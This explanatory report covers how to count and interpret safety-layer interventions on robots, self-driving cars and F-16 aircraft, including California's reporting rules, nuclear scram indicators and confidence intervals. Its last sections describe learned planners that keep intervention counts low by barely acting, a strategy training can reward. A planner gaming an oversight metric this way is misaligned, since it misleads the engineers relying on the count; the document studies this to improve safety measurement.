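Chattering can itself cause harm, and *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) lists gearbox fatigue, heat and structural resonance as hazards for ground vehicles and four-legged robots. It measures chattering by the total variation of the command, which is the sum of all its changes, up or down. Suppose the planner wants 1.0 metres per second and the filter allows 0.4. One smooth trim goes down by 0.6 and back up by 0.6, for a total of 1.2. Fifty separate dips of the same size total 60. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use a similar measure, based on how fast the commands change from step to step.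 Either number is worth logging, because an episode count that merges the dips can't distinguish chattering from a steady correction.

Merging them is the usual way to get a sensible count. For example, interventions with the same cause and less than one second between them might count as one, so the 50 dips at the loading dock become a single episode. The count depends on the gap chosen. If a filter acts briefly at 0, 0.3, 0.6, 8.0, 8.2 and 30 seconds, there are six interventions without merging, three with a one-second gap and two with a ten-second gap. A long gap can also merge events that are really separate, such as a worker reaching in front of the arm every five seconds. Keeping the raw times is safest, because anyone can then recount with a different gap.

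Engineers can also reduce the chattering itself. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026), on industrial process control, mentions two restrictions on switching. A dead band ignores small crossings of the limit, and a minimum dwell time prevents the system from switching again until a set time has passed. The paper adds that good controller design usually makes both unnecessary. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) shows that its dwell-time rule never increases the number of switches. A merging rule never increases the count either, but it changes only the log, while a dwell time changes what the robot does.

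A safety filter's dwell time should apply only to returning control to the planner, because a filter that had to wait before stepping in again could let the robot hit something. The rover described by Phan and colleagues gets this right by applying its stricter condition to the return of control.

Checking more often can also reduce chatter. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025) reports that one filter's chatter disappeared when the time step was shorter. So a faster computer could reduce the number of episodes in a log even if the planner stayed the same.

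### What to divide by

A rate is a count divided by exposure, and the choice of exposure depends on what someone wants to know.

| Exposure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Control steps | What share of the planner's commands does the filter alter? |
| Hours of operation | How often will people on site have to deal with an intervention? |
| Task cycles | How many jobs does the safety layer interrupt? |
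| Kilometres | How many interventions should an operator expect on a given route? |
| Hazardous encounters | When a hazard comes up, how often does the safety layer have to act? |

Rates per hour and per encounter can rank the same robots in opposite orders. A robot in a quiet storeroom might have 2 interventions in 100 hours and meet people 10 times, while one in a busy corridor might have 10 interventions in 100 hours and meet people 500 times. The corridor robot would have five times as many interventions per hour, but a tenth as many per encounter (2% against 20%).

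Encounters are the hardest to count, because their definition can't depend on the safety layer's own alarms. If an encounter is defined as anything that triggers the safety layer, the rate will always be 100%. A definition such as "a person within 1.5 metres of the moving arm" works if a separate sensor measures the distance.

A rate per hour should count only the time when the planner was in control and the robot was working. An arm with three interventions in a ten-hour shift has a rate of 0.3 per hour if the whole shift is counted, but 0.5 if it stood idle for four hours and those are left out. Speed also matters, because a delivery robot that halves its speed and still has one intervention an hour has twice as many per kilometre.

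### Warranted, spurious and missed

An intervention is warranted if harm would have followed without it, and spurious if not. An intervention is missed if the safety layer should have acted but didn't. In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand similarly divide the failures of industrial safety systems into those where the system doesn't perform on demand and those where it performs without a demand.

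| | Harm would have followed | No harm would have followed |
|---|---|---|
| The safety layer acted | Warranted intervention | Spurious intervention |
| The safety layer did not act | Missed intervention | Normal operation |

Only the top row creates entries in an intervention log, because the safety layer writes an entry only when it acts. When it fails to act on a hazard, it usually hasn't detected it. The robot in the earlier example meets 10 real hazards in 10,000 passes. A safety layer that catches nine of them and makes 20 needless stops leaves 29 entries. One that catches only five and makes the same 20 needless stops leaves 25. The worse layer's log shows fewer interventions and doesn't record the five hazards that layer missed.

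Finding missed interventions requires another source of evidence, such as contact sensors, injury reports, a camera that doesn't feed the safety layer, or people watching a random sample of video. Even these won't catch a near miss that nobody felt and no camera covered.

Sorting the top row also requires someone to judge what would have happened without the intervention. For a robot, the best method is often a filter-off test, which replays the situation in simulation with the planner in sole control. The test depends on a good model of how people move, and some episodes will stay undecided. These should have their own label, because a reviewer under pressure to show that the robot is productive, or that the safety layer is worth its price, will be tempted to classify them in whichever way supports that claim.

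Industrial engineers partly avoid this problem. Lundteigen and Rausand call a trip spurious if no *specified* demand was present. When pressure in a tank passes the set point, the shutdown is a response to a demand, even if the tank would have held. Checking for a specified demand is much easier than establishing whether harm would have followed, but it makes the safety layer look better than it is if the set point is too cautious. Lundteigen and Rausand also separate two kinds of false demand. Reflected sunlight that a detector mistakes for a fire is a sensing error. A welder's torch is a real flame, but it doesn't call for a shutdown. For a robot, the equivalents might be a reflection in a glass door and a person on the far side of it, which would need different repairs.

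Some warranted interventions fail, such as when the drone's safe controller in *SOTER* started too late. They belong in the top left cell, with a note of the outcome.

### Demand rate

Safety engineers usually want to know how often equipment has to respond, which is not the same as how often it acts. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, define demands as the events to which a safety system should respond so that the equipment reaches a safe state. For a robot, the demand rate is

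(warranted interventions + missed interventions) / exposure.

An intervention log gives warranted plus spurious interventions instead, so it can be wrong in both directions.

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into three modes by demand rate. Demands come at most once a year in low-demand mode and more often in high-demand mode. In continuous mode, the function keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation. Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, gives the household smoke alarm as an example of a device that senses constantly but rarely faces a demand. A light curtain that workers reach through all day is in high-demand mode, and a barrier function that shapes most of an arm's movements is closer to continuous mode.

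The demand rate matters because it feeds directly into the accident rate. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode*, use the relation

hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand.

In one example, a valve has to open when gas pressure builds up in a drum at an oil and gas plant. With two demands a year, the valve system is allowed to fail on one demand in 200, but with five a year, it is allowed to fail on only one in 500. Both limits work out to about one failure in 100 years, which a mechanical backup has to cover.

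The same calculation applies to a robot whose safety layer faces one demand per 100 hours and fails on one demand in 1,000. Harm then occurs about once in 100,000 hours. If an update to the planner doubles the number of demands, harm occurs twice as often, even though the safety layer is still as reliable.

This relation may not hold when demands are frequent. Suppose a relay behind a light curtain welds shut. If people reach through the curtain hundreds of times a day, somebody will do so within minutes of the failure, and doubling the traffic hardly changes the risk. The risk depends on how many times an hour the hardware fails, and Lundteigen and colleagues point out that the permitted hourly failure rate does not depend on the demand rate. But if a camera system overlooks one person in 1,000, every encounter is a new chance of failure, so twice as many encounters mean twice as many misses.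 Safety layers that rely on neural networks for perception can fail in both ways.

### Refineries and reactors

The oil and chemical industries already treat demands on safety systems as a warning sign. *Recommended Practice 754* (2021), from the American Petroleum Institute (API), sorts safety indicators for refineries and petrochemical plants into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 cover releases of dangerous material, Tier 3 covers demands on safety systems and other near misses, and Tier 4 covers how well a company manages safety.

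The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) includes the number of times a valid signal calls on a mechanical shutdown system, "whether or not the device actually responds". A robot's log could likewise record every signal that should stop the robot and, separately, whether it stopped. The log would then show when a jammed brake prevented a stop, but it would miss cases where no sensor detected a person.

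CCPS considers Tier 3 figures too specific to each site to compare between companies. It also says that a rise in near-miss reports can be a good sign at first, because people have started to report what they used to ignore. Both points probably apply to robots. A warehouse's intervention rate should go up just after it improves its logging.

Nuclear power has a stricter count, which regulators do use to compare plants. A scram is a rapid shutdown of a reactor, typically by inserting control rods. NEI (2013), the US industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, publishes the official guideline, which it produces jointly with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The indicator is

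7,000 × unplanned scrams in the last four quarters / critical hours in the same period.

Critical hours are the hours in which the reactor sustains a chain reaction, and 7,000 of them are about a year's operation at 80% availability. Shutdowns caused by a spurious signal count, but those that are part of a planned test don't. Partial insertions of control rods count only if a scram follows. A separate indicator covers unplanned power changes of more than 20%, just as a robot's log might record slowed motion separately from stops.

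NEI also has a merging rule. If operators reduce power because of a fault and the same fault then leads to an unplanned scram, the episode counts once, as a scram. If the scram has a different cause, both events count. A robot's merging rule should also depend on cause as well as timing. Otherwise, a person stepping into the path of an arm just after a sensor glitch would be counted as part of the glitch.

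The scram count includes shutdowns that operators order by hand. According to the NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000), some in the industry objected that operators might hesitate to shut down a reactor if it counted against the plant. Volunteer plants tried a different indicator for six months, but the NRC decided that the alternative would be less effective and wouldn't reduce the unintended consequences, so it kept manual scrams in the count. The worry still seems reasonable for robots, because a supervisor whose bonus depends on few takeovers will sometimes take over late.

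According to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*, a new edition of the guideline has applied since January 2025, and the indicator still covers both manual and automatic scrams. CNSC's *Reactor Trip Rate (RTR)* (2024), a reporting form from Canada's nuclear regulator, also uses 7,000 hours, but its trip entry covers automatic trips. Two countries' rates can therefore have the same units without measuring quite the same thing.

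Plants and the NRC settle disputes about counting through a formal question process. Riti (2026) reports in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* that four of the eight questions since 2022 concerned one indicator, for scrams "with complications". Riti writes for NEI, which wants to drop that indicator, but the figure suggests that a category needing case-by-case judgement will cause disputes, even in an industry with decades of practice at counting.

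### How much a small count can show

Robots have run for far fewer hours than reactors, and their safety layers may act only a few times in a trial. API says a statistically valid indicator needs, among other things, a consistent definition and a minimum amount of data. The NRC doesn't display a scram rate for a reactor with under 2,400 critical hours in a year, because a single scram could push the rate over a threshold. One scram in 2,300 hours gives a rate of 3.04, which is above the 3.0 threshold for possible extra NRC inspections.

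The usual statistical model is the Poisson distribution, which Lundteigen and Rausand use for spurious trips. If events happen independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of exactly n events in time t is

(λt)ⁿ e^(−λt) / n!

With no events, this becomes e^(−λt). Suppose a robot runs for 300 hours without an intervention. If the true rate were one per 100 hours, λt would be 3, and the chance of this happening would be e⁻³, or about 5%. So one per 100 hours is the 95% upper limit on the rate. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 hours is too short to establish that. For any run without interventions, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of hours.

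Five interventions in 1,000 hours give a best estimate of 5 per 1,000 hours, with a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 11.7. The chance of seeing five or more interventions is 2.5% if the true rate is 1.6, and the chance of seeing five or fewer is also 2.5% if the true rate is 11.7. Ten times as much data at the same rate, 50 interventions in 10,000 hours, narrows the interval to about 3.7 to 6.6 per 1,000 hours.

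Comparisons need even more data. Suppose two planners each run for 1,000 hours, and one has 5 interventions while the other has 10. If both had the same true rate, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. A press release could call this a 50% reduction, but the counts are almost no evidence that the true rates differ.

The nuclear thresholds have the same weakness. In NEI's worked example, a reactor has 6 scrams in 8,183 critical hours, a rate of 5.1 per 7,000 critical hours. The 95% interval runs from about 1.9 to 11.2, which extends from the normal band to one that requires a regulatory response. A rough number is good enough for the NRC's purpose, which is to decide where to look more closely.

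These intervals assume that events are independent, but a robot's often aren't. A shiny table that confuses the depth camera may cause four interventions in an afternoon. Suppose a log has 20 interventions in 1,000 hours, caused by five faults with four interventions each. Treating the 20 as independent gives an interval of about 12 to 31. But only the five faults were independent, so the interval should be four times the one for five events, or about 6.5 to 47. Merging doesn't fix this, because the four interventions from one fault may be an hour apart.

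Software updates break the assumption of a constant rate. If all five interventions in the 1,000 hours came before an update at the halfway point, the combined figure of 5 per 1,000 hours describes neither version. The old version's rate was 10 per 1,000 hours, while the new one has had no interventions in 500 hours. That puts the upper limit for the new version at 6 per 1,000 hours, so its true rate could still be higher than the combined figure.

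A developer that updates its planner every week may never collect enough hours on any version to estimate its intervention rate well. If one robot works 100 hours in a week with no interventions, the developer can conclude only that the rate is probably below 3 per 100 hours. A fleet of 50 robots with no interventions would collect 5,000 hours in the same week and lower that limit to 0.06 per 100 hours, provided that the robots' interventions are independent. They may not be, because the robots all run the same software and one bad update could affect all of them on the same day.

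Developers can combine hours from different versions if they have good reason to think an update, such as a change to the display, didn't affect the robot's movements. That is hard to argue after the planner has been retrained. They can instead replay recorded situations through the new planner in simulation to check quickly whether old problems have returned, but they can't learn from this how often the new planner gets into situations that the old one never met.

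## How often do safety layers intervene in practice?

The safety layer in one self-driving car was in control for about 8% of the driving time. In one squadron of fighter jets, the safety layer activated needlessly three times in 1,000 flying hours. These figures are hard to compare because the first is a share of time and the second is a count of events. The safety layers were also overriding different things, a learned planner in the car and human pilots in the jets.

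### Robots

Some of the robot experiments described earlier give a rough intervention rate. In *SOTER*, a safe controller averted a potential failure 109 times in 104 simulated hours, or about once every 14 kilometres of flight. Agarwal's filter altered about a quarter of a robot arm's commands. But the researchers chose how difficult these tests were, and most of Agarwal's involved an obstacle moving around the arm. The same arm might need no corrections all day if it were packing boxes in an empty room.

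In a workplace, many stops have nothing to do with the planner. If workers reach through a light curtain 200 times a shift to collect parts, the robot will stop 200 times even if its planner is perfect. A useful field count would therefore list stops by cause and include the hours the planner was in control. Agility's Digit robots had worked 65,000 hours for customers by September 2026, but calculating a stop rate would also require the number of stops.

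Cars and military aircraft offer fuller records, partly because public agencies regulate the cars and fly the aircraft.

### California's disengagement reports

Under California's old rules, companies testing self-driving cars on public roads had to report "disengagements" to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined these mainly as cases where the car left autonomous mode because of a detected failure in the technology, or where safety required the test driver to switch the mode off and take control immediately.

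The totals therefore mixed technical faults with human decisions. They also left out any automatic override that didn't end autonomous mode. For example, if a separate braking program stopped the car for a pedestrian and the car then drove on by itself, the company had no disengagement to report.

Somebody also had to judge whether each takeover had been necessary for safety. Suppose a test driver takes over 100 times in 100,000 miles, and simulations later suggest that the car would have handled the situation safely in 80 of those cases. The company would report one disengagement per 1,000 miles if it counted all 100 takeovers, but one per 5,000 miles if it counted only the other 20.

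The rule's wording seems to favour the second company, but the California DMV describes the rule more broadly. It writes in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that companies had to report any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. A company that followed this reading would have looked worse than one that followed the text. The DMV has now dropped disengagement reports because it found they did not provide "meaningful safety insights".

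### What California requires now

The department announced the new rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. For test vehicles, the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires monthly reports of the miles driven in autonomous mode and of three kinds of event:

| Event | What a company has to report | Who or what intervenes |
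|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | A person |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car gets stuck and needs help to move | Usually a person, after the car has stopped |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more | The automated driving system |

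Unlike the old totals, this separates human takeovers from automatic braking. Companies must also report every system failure that leads to a takeover, whatever a simulation predicts would have happened, so the second company in the example could no longer leave out 80 takeovers based on a simulation.

For each hard-braking event, the company has to state what kind of object the system detected, how far away it was and how fast the gap was closing. The company can also answer "no recognized object", which should make it easier to find the kind of needless braking that led to Zoox's recall.

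The braking threshold leaves a lot out, however. A car that brakes from 20 metres per second to a standstill at 4.9 metres per second squared creates no entry, but one that brakes at 5.1 metres per second squared for 0.6 seconds does. Braking on streets with limits below 35 mph doesn't count, although cars meet many of the pedestrians there. Reports also don't have to show whether the planner chose to brake or a separate safety layer overrode it.

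The category of system failures may also omit the takeovers that reveal most about a planner. If a car with no malfunction edges towards a cyclist because its planner has misjudged the gap, the test driver will take over, but the company could argue that nothing failed. Others could argue that this was a failure, since the definition includes degraded performance and the list of possible causes includes the actions of other road users. The department reasonably wanted to stop routine takeovers from obscuring the serious ones, but this may remove evidence that would help people judge a planner.

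These reporting duties start 120 days after the regulations take effect. Some provisions applied as soon as the department announced them. If the 120 days run from that date, reporting would have started in late August 2026, so there are at most a few months of data so far. The rules may also change. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the Teamsters union in California has said it will challenge them in court, and senior state and federal politicians have promised to undo them.

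### A learned driver with a rule-based fallback

The figure of about 8% comes from *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), a paper on self-driving cars from a Toyota subsidiary. Learned planners have changed a lot since, so the figure is mainly of historical interest, but the design is close to those described earlier. The planner was a neural network trained to imitate 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. A rule-based fallback layer checked that the car could physically follow each proposed path, and that the path obeyed the traffic rules and stayed clear of the places where other road users were likely to be. If a path failed, the layer generated alternatives, such as keeping a set distance from the vehicle ahead or making an emergency stop, and chose the acceptable one closest to the planner's original path.

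The team drove the car for more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco, with safety drivers supervising. The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. The paper doesn't give the number of interventions, so that share could reflect a few long ones or many short ones. It also doesn't include how often the safety drivers took over.

The layer intervened 7.9% of the time, but some of those interventions may only have spared the passengers a jolt, because the team usually set the limits on acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) for comfort. The layer also didn't check how close the car came to the lane boundary, so the planner may have been unsafe at times when the layer didn't intervene. In one simulated failure, the car was already near the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback couldn't keep a comfortable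 distance.

Vitelli and colleagues also tested the planner in simulation with and without the fallback layer. Per 1,000 miles, the planner had 91.5 collisions on its own and 4.6 with the layer. The simulator counted a collision whenever the car came within 5 centimetres of an object or the road's edge, so these counts include some near misses. With the layer, close calls fell from 74.5 to 45.0 per 1,000 miles, but the car fell well behind the human driver's pace more often, 277.0 times compared with 213.9. The team considered this a necessary trade-off.

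At the simulated collision rates, the planner alone would have had about 14 collisions in 150 miles on the road, and the planner with its fallback about 0.7. At the lower rate, a 150-mile drive has about a 50% chance of no collisions, so even a collision-free road test would have been weak evidence for that rate.

The reasons for the simulated interventions were more informative than their number. The team reviewed the planner's failures by hand and found that it took corners too tightly and treated large vehicles as about the same size as other vehicles. Developers can use findings like these to improve the next version.

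### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a safety layer for human pilots. It prevents crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, usually because the pilot is disoriented or has lost consciousness under high g-forces. When the system predicts such a crash, it takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g, and then returns control to the pilot.

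*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' priorities for Auto GCAS in order: doing no harm to the pilot or aircraft, not interfering with the mission, and avoiding collisions. Pilots can switch the system off, and it can't save them when it is off, which helps explain why avoiding collisions came last. Earlier systems mainly gave warnings, which were prone to false alarms and no use to an unconscious pilot.

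To find out what pilots would tolerate, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up at their own comfort limit. They used the results to define a "nuisance budget", the time between when pilots stop regarding an automatic pull-up as needless and the last moment when a full-strength pull-up would still clear the ground. For example, if pilots accept a pull-up from 5.5 seconds before impact and the aircraft needs to start one at least 4 seconds before impact, the budget is 1.5 seconds, and the system has to act within it. Earlier designers had used height above the ground, which is a poor guide because an aircraft in a steep dive needs to pull up much higher than one in a shallow descent.

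The system also shows two arrows on the pilot's display that move toward each other as a pull-up becomes likely. Test pilots liked being able to anticipate the pull-up. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that one of the pilots was a trainee from an allied country who had passed out under high g-forces. These saves are warranted interventions, in the sense used earlier, and the evidence for them is unusually good because an aircraft diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed without the system.

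The number of saves doesn't show how often the system acts, because it excludes nuisance activations. It also doesn't show how often the system fails. AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, but that is a design figure, not a result from the fleet.

The test programme, which ended in 2010, recorded many more interventions. Air Combat Command, another part of the US Air Force, reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 flights without a failure. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* gives more than 2,000 automatic recoveries for the same period, perhaps because the project also tested recoveries that the pilot starts by hand. The 1,670 pull-ups are good evidence of reliability. By the rule of three, which divides three by the number of trials, the system probably fails on fewer than one in about 560 demands, provided that real emergencies resemble the tests. But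 the rate of 16 pull-ups per flight doesn't show how often the system intervenes in normal flying, because the test pilots were deliberately aiming at the ground.

### Three needless pull-ups in 1,000 hours

The count of nuisance activations comes from a much less formal source. A pilot from the 422nd, a US Air Force test squadron, told Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, that the squadron's pilots had three nuisance pull-ups in 1,000 hours of flying. The pilot also mentioned one caused by rising terrain during strafing (firing at targets on the ground), but it isn't clear whether that was one of the three. Another test pilot said there were few unnecessary pull-ups, mostly during formation flying or hard manoeuvring, and that they were easy to cancel.

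Three nuisance pull-ups in 1,000 hours give a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 8.8 per 1,000 hours, and a test squadron flies differently from an ordinary one, so the rate supports only a rough calculation. If a fleet of 600 F-16s flew 200 hours per aircraft each year, or 120,000 hours in all, it would have about 360 nuisance pull-ups a year at the squadron's rate. According to an earlier AFRL tally, the system saved 10 aircraft between September 2014 and July 2020, or fewer than two a year.

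On those assumptions, the system would make around 200 needless pull-ups for every aircraft it saved, and the interval runs from about 40 to 600. Yet the test pilots interviewed by Lyons and colleagues trusted the system, mainly because it avoided false alarms. A pilot who flies 200 hours a year would have a needless pull-up less than once a year, and that rate probably matters more to the pilot's trust than the ratio of needless pull-ups to aircraft saved.

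The intervention rate also depends on the software version. Since 2010, engineers have adjusted the predicted flight paths, the recovery manoeuvre and the height margins to protect pilots in more situations and reduce unnecessary interventions.

### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 modified by the US Air Force so that experimental software can fly it. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, reported that AI agents from four organisations had flown it, with a safety pilot on board to take over if anything went wrong. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 such flights in December 2022. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports a total of 21 by September 2023, including practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

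The X-62A has two safeguards against its experimental software. The safety pilot can switch the software off at any time. An automatic system of "safety trips" also monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. If the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the AI agent, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. The Air Force had proved this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged for the AI flights. An official involved told AFRL that the system's design let the team update an agent and fly it again within hours.

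Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the safety pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Defense News reports more broadly that the pilots never had to take over. These reports count human takeovers, and Kohler doesn't say how many automatic trips there were. There may have been none, since a trip hands control to the safety pilot, but the officials may have meant only that the pilots never chose to intervene, in which case trips could still have occurred.

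Bill Gray, the test school's chief test pilot and a safety pilot in the programme, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially", though he could have been recalling flights from before the AI programme.

Even with no interventions of any kind, 21 flights are too few to show that interventions are rare, because the true rate could still be as high as about one in seven flights. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software and flew several different agents over those flights, so no single version flew all 21.

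In later tests, an AI agent intercepted a live target 27 times over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes tests in April 2026 that included stricter safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user, but gives no figure for how often those rules were triggered.

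### A filter that the pilot tried to defeat

The X-62A has also carried a software safety filter based on barrier functions. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe tests in September 2024 in which a person flew the aircraft, although the filter can also supervise an AI agent. It blends the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees. The weight on the backup is

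λ = e^(−βh),

where h is the remaining safety margin and β is a positive constant. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero and λ is 1, so the backup has full control. Far from the edge, λ is close to zero and the pilot hardly notices the filter.

The filter completed all 14 planned tests in five flights. In some tests, the pilot tried to break through a limit. For example, the pilot climbed towards a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dived towards a floor of 18,700 feet, and the filter kept the aircraft between the two. In another test, the pilot pulled back hard to exceed a limit of 4 g. The filter never commanded more than 4 g, but the aircraft took a moment to respond and overshot the limit by a fraction of a g.

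Singletary and colleagues count this as a success, which is reasonable because the pilot had commanded far more. Counting every breach of a limit, however small, would give the same flight a different score. Like other filters that blend commands, this one is almost never fully off, so the number of interventions would depend on the smallest value of λ counted as an intervention.

### Why these figures can't be pooled

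The table lists the main counts without ranking them.

| Machine and who was in control | What was counted | Result | Exposure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone, unverified software | Potential failures that a safe controller averted | 109 | 104 simulated hours | Desai and colleagues |
| Car, learned planner | Share of driving time under the fallback layer | 7.9% | More than 150 miles | Vitelli and colleagues |
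| F-16s in service, human pilots | Aircraft saved | 11 | Since September 2014, flying hours not given | AFRL |
| F-16s in a test squadron, human pilots | Nuisance pull-ups | 3 | 1,000 hours | A pilot quoted by Fighter Sweep |
| F-16 test programme, human pilots | Pull-ups, mostly provoked | 1,670 | 103 flights | Air Combat Command |
| X-62A, AI agents | Takeovers by safety pilots | 0 | 21 flights | Defense News |
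| X-62A, human pilot | Tests in which the filter held its limits | 14 of 14 | 5 flights | Singletary and colleagues |

In every case, the people who built, tested or flew the machine produced the numbers and chose what to count. The numbers aren't necessarily wrong, but they reflect what mattered to those people. The Air Force wanted to know how many pilots its system had saved, and Vitelli and colleagues wanted to know how much of the driving their planner could do. The counts from real roads and ordinary flying leave out missed interventions. The cars and aircraft also had trained people on board, so the figures don't show what would have happened with the safety layer alone.

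The two figures can't be meaningfully compared or averaged, even in the same unit. If each of the squadron's three nuisance pull-ups lasted five seconds, the safety layer was needlessly in control for 15 seconds in 1,000 hours, or about 0.0004% of the time. The car's fallback layer was in control for a share nearly 20,000 times as large. But Auto GCAS waits until a crash is seconds away, while the car's fallback layer also acted on red lights, rights of way and uncomfortable steering. The F-16 figure also leaves out warranted pull-ups, while the car's figure includes every intervention.

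A fair comparison would change only the planner and keep the car, the streets, the fallback layer and its settings the same. If a retrained planner then reduced the fallback layer's share of the driving from 7.9% to 4%, over enough miles to rule out chance, the drop would at least be evidence about the planner.

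## Does a low intervention rate show that the planner is competent?

Not by itself. A safety layer makes a warranted intervention only if the robot meets a hazard, the planner responds with an unsafe command, and the layer catches it. Spurious interventions add to the count, so over any period

interventions = hazardous encounters × chance of an unsafe command × chance of a catch + spurious interventions.

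Of these factors, only the chance of an unsafe command depends mainly on the planner's skill. Two hypothetical robots show how much the other factors can matter.

| Per 100 hours | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous encounters | 100 | 4 |
| Chance of an unsafe command in each | 2% | 50% |
| Unsafe commands | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Share that the safety layer catches | 95% | 50% |
| Warranted interventions | 1.9 | 1.0 |
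| Spurious interventions | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Interventions in the log** | **2.0** | **1.0** |
| **Missed interventions** | **0.1** | **1.0** |

Robot B has half as many interventions as robot A but is ten times as dangerous. The demand rate doesn't show this difference either, because both robots need the safety layer twice per 100 hours. B's planner is 25 times as likely to mishandle a hazard, but B works somewhere with a twenty-fifth as many hazards.

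If B's planner did A's job with A's safety layer, it would issue 50 unsafe commands per 100 hours, and the layer would catch 47.5 and miss 2.5. A manager who had seen only the two logs might well have made that swap. More hours of logging would narrow the confidence limits on both rates, but wouldn't show whether B's low rate came from a good planner, a quiet building or a safety layer that misses half of what it should catch.

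### What else moves the rate

Moving a robot to an easier route lowers its intervention rate without changing the planner, and harder conditions raise the rate. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) describes a simulated car driven by a neural network, with a separate monitor that watched for obstacles with a laser sensor and braked if a crash was close. With the same network driving, doubling the number of other vehicles in the town increased the crashes prevented by the monitor from about 0.17 to 0.31 per kilometre.

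The choice of safety layer can matter as much. Tabbara and colleagues ran one simple controller through the same 50 simulated scenes with different filters. The controller had to move a block while avoiding other objects, and without a filter it hit one in 76% of scenes. A set of filters, each trained for a single object, overrode it on 17.7% of time steps, while one general filter trained on all of the objects overrode it on 8.8%. Collision rates were about equal, at 48% and 46%, a difference of one scene. Judging the controller by its intervention rate would therefore have made it seem twice as good with the general filter.

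A lower intervention rate can also go with worse protection. In a wiping task where the filters had to rely on camera images, the general filter overrode the controller on 12.5% of steps and the separate filters on 17.9%, but collisions occurred in 72% of scenes with the general filter and 58% with the separate ones. The collision gap is seven scenes out of 50, so some of it may be due to chance.

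Designers also choose how cautious a filter should be. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, write that a conservative filter overrides a competent planner "early and often". They tested a barrier-function filter at two settings on a small simulated racing car. With normal grip, the car never crashed at either setting, and the cautious one slowed it by about a second a lap. When they reduced the grip without giving the filter that information, the car crashed in 10 of 60 laps at the permissive setting and in none at the cautious one. The cautious setting's extra overrides would have looked unnecessary with normal grip, and they would have revealed little about the planner at either level of grip.

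A safety layer can be too cautious, though. In *CMP*, Cheng, Wei and colleagues (2026) limited how far the commands to a four-legged robot with an arm could stray from motions its controller had mastered. On familiar tasks, switching from their preferred limit to the tightest one raised the average error in the gripper's position from 4.5 to 15.6 centimetres and lowered the share of runs without a fall or other unsafe event from 94.7% to 84.2%. Someone who saw only the filtered robot could easily blame the controller for the poor performance. But when the targets were behind the robot, where the controller had little skill, the tightest limit raised the share of safe runs from 46.9% to 82.5%.

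Borquez and Fisac propose varying the filter's caution with the planner's confidence, measured by how familiar the sensor readings look. In their tests, this produced no crashes and faster laps than the cautious setting. But it would make an intervention rate even harder to interpret, because a planner that is wrong in a familiar-looking place would get a permissive filter, which would intervene less even though the planner needed more correction.

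A planner can keep its intervention rate low by hardly doing anything. A delivery robot that waits until a corridor is completely empty may go for weeks without an override but deliver very little.

### When the rate becomes a target

A planner can learn that last strategy if its training penalizes interventions. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) trained planners by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward. In one task, a simulated robot had to drive to the correct one of several buttons while obstacles moved around it. The safety layer worked like Black-Box Simplex, and its escape plan was to stop the robot.

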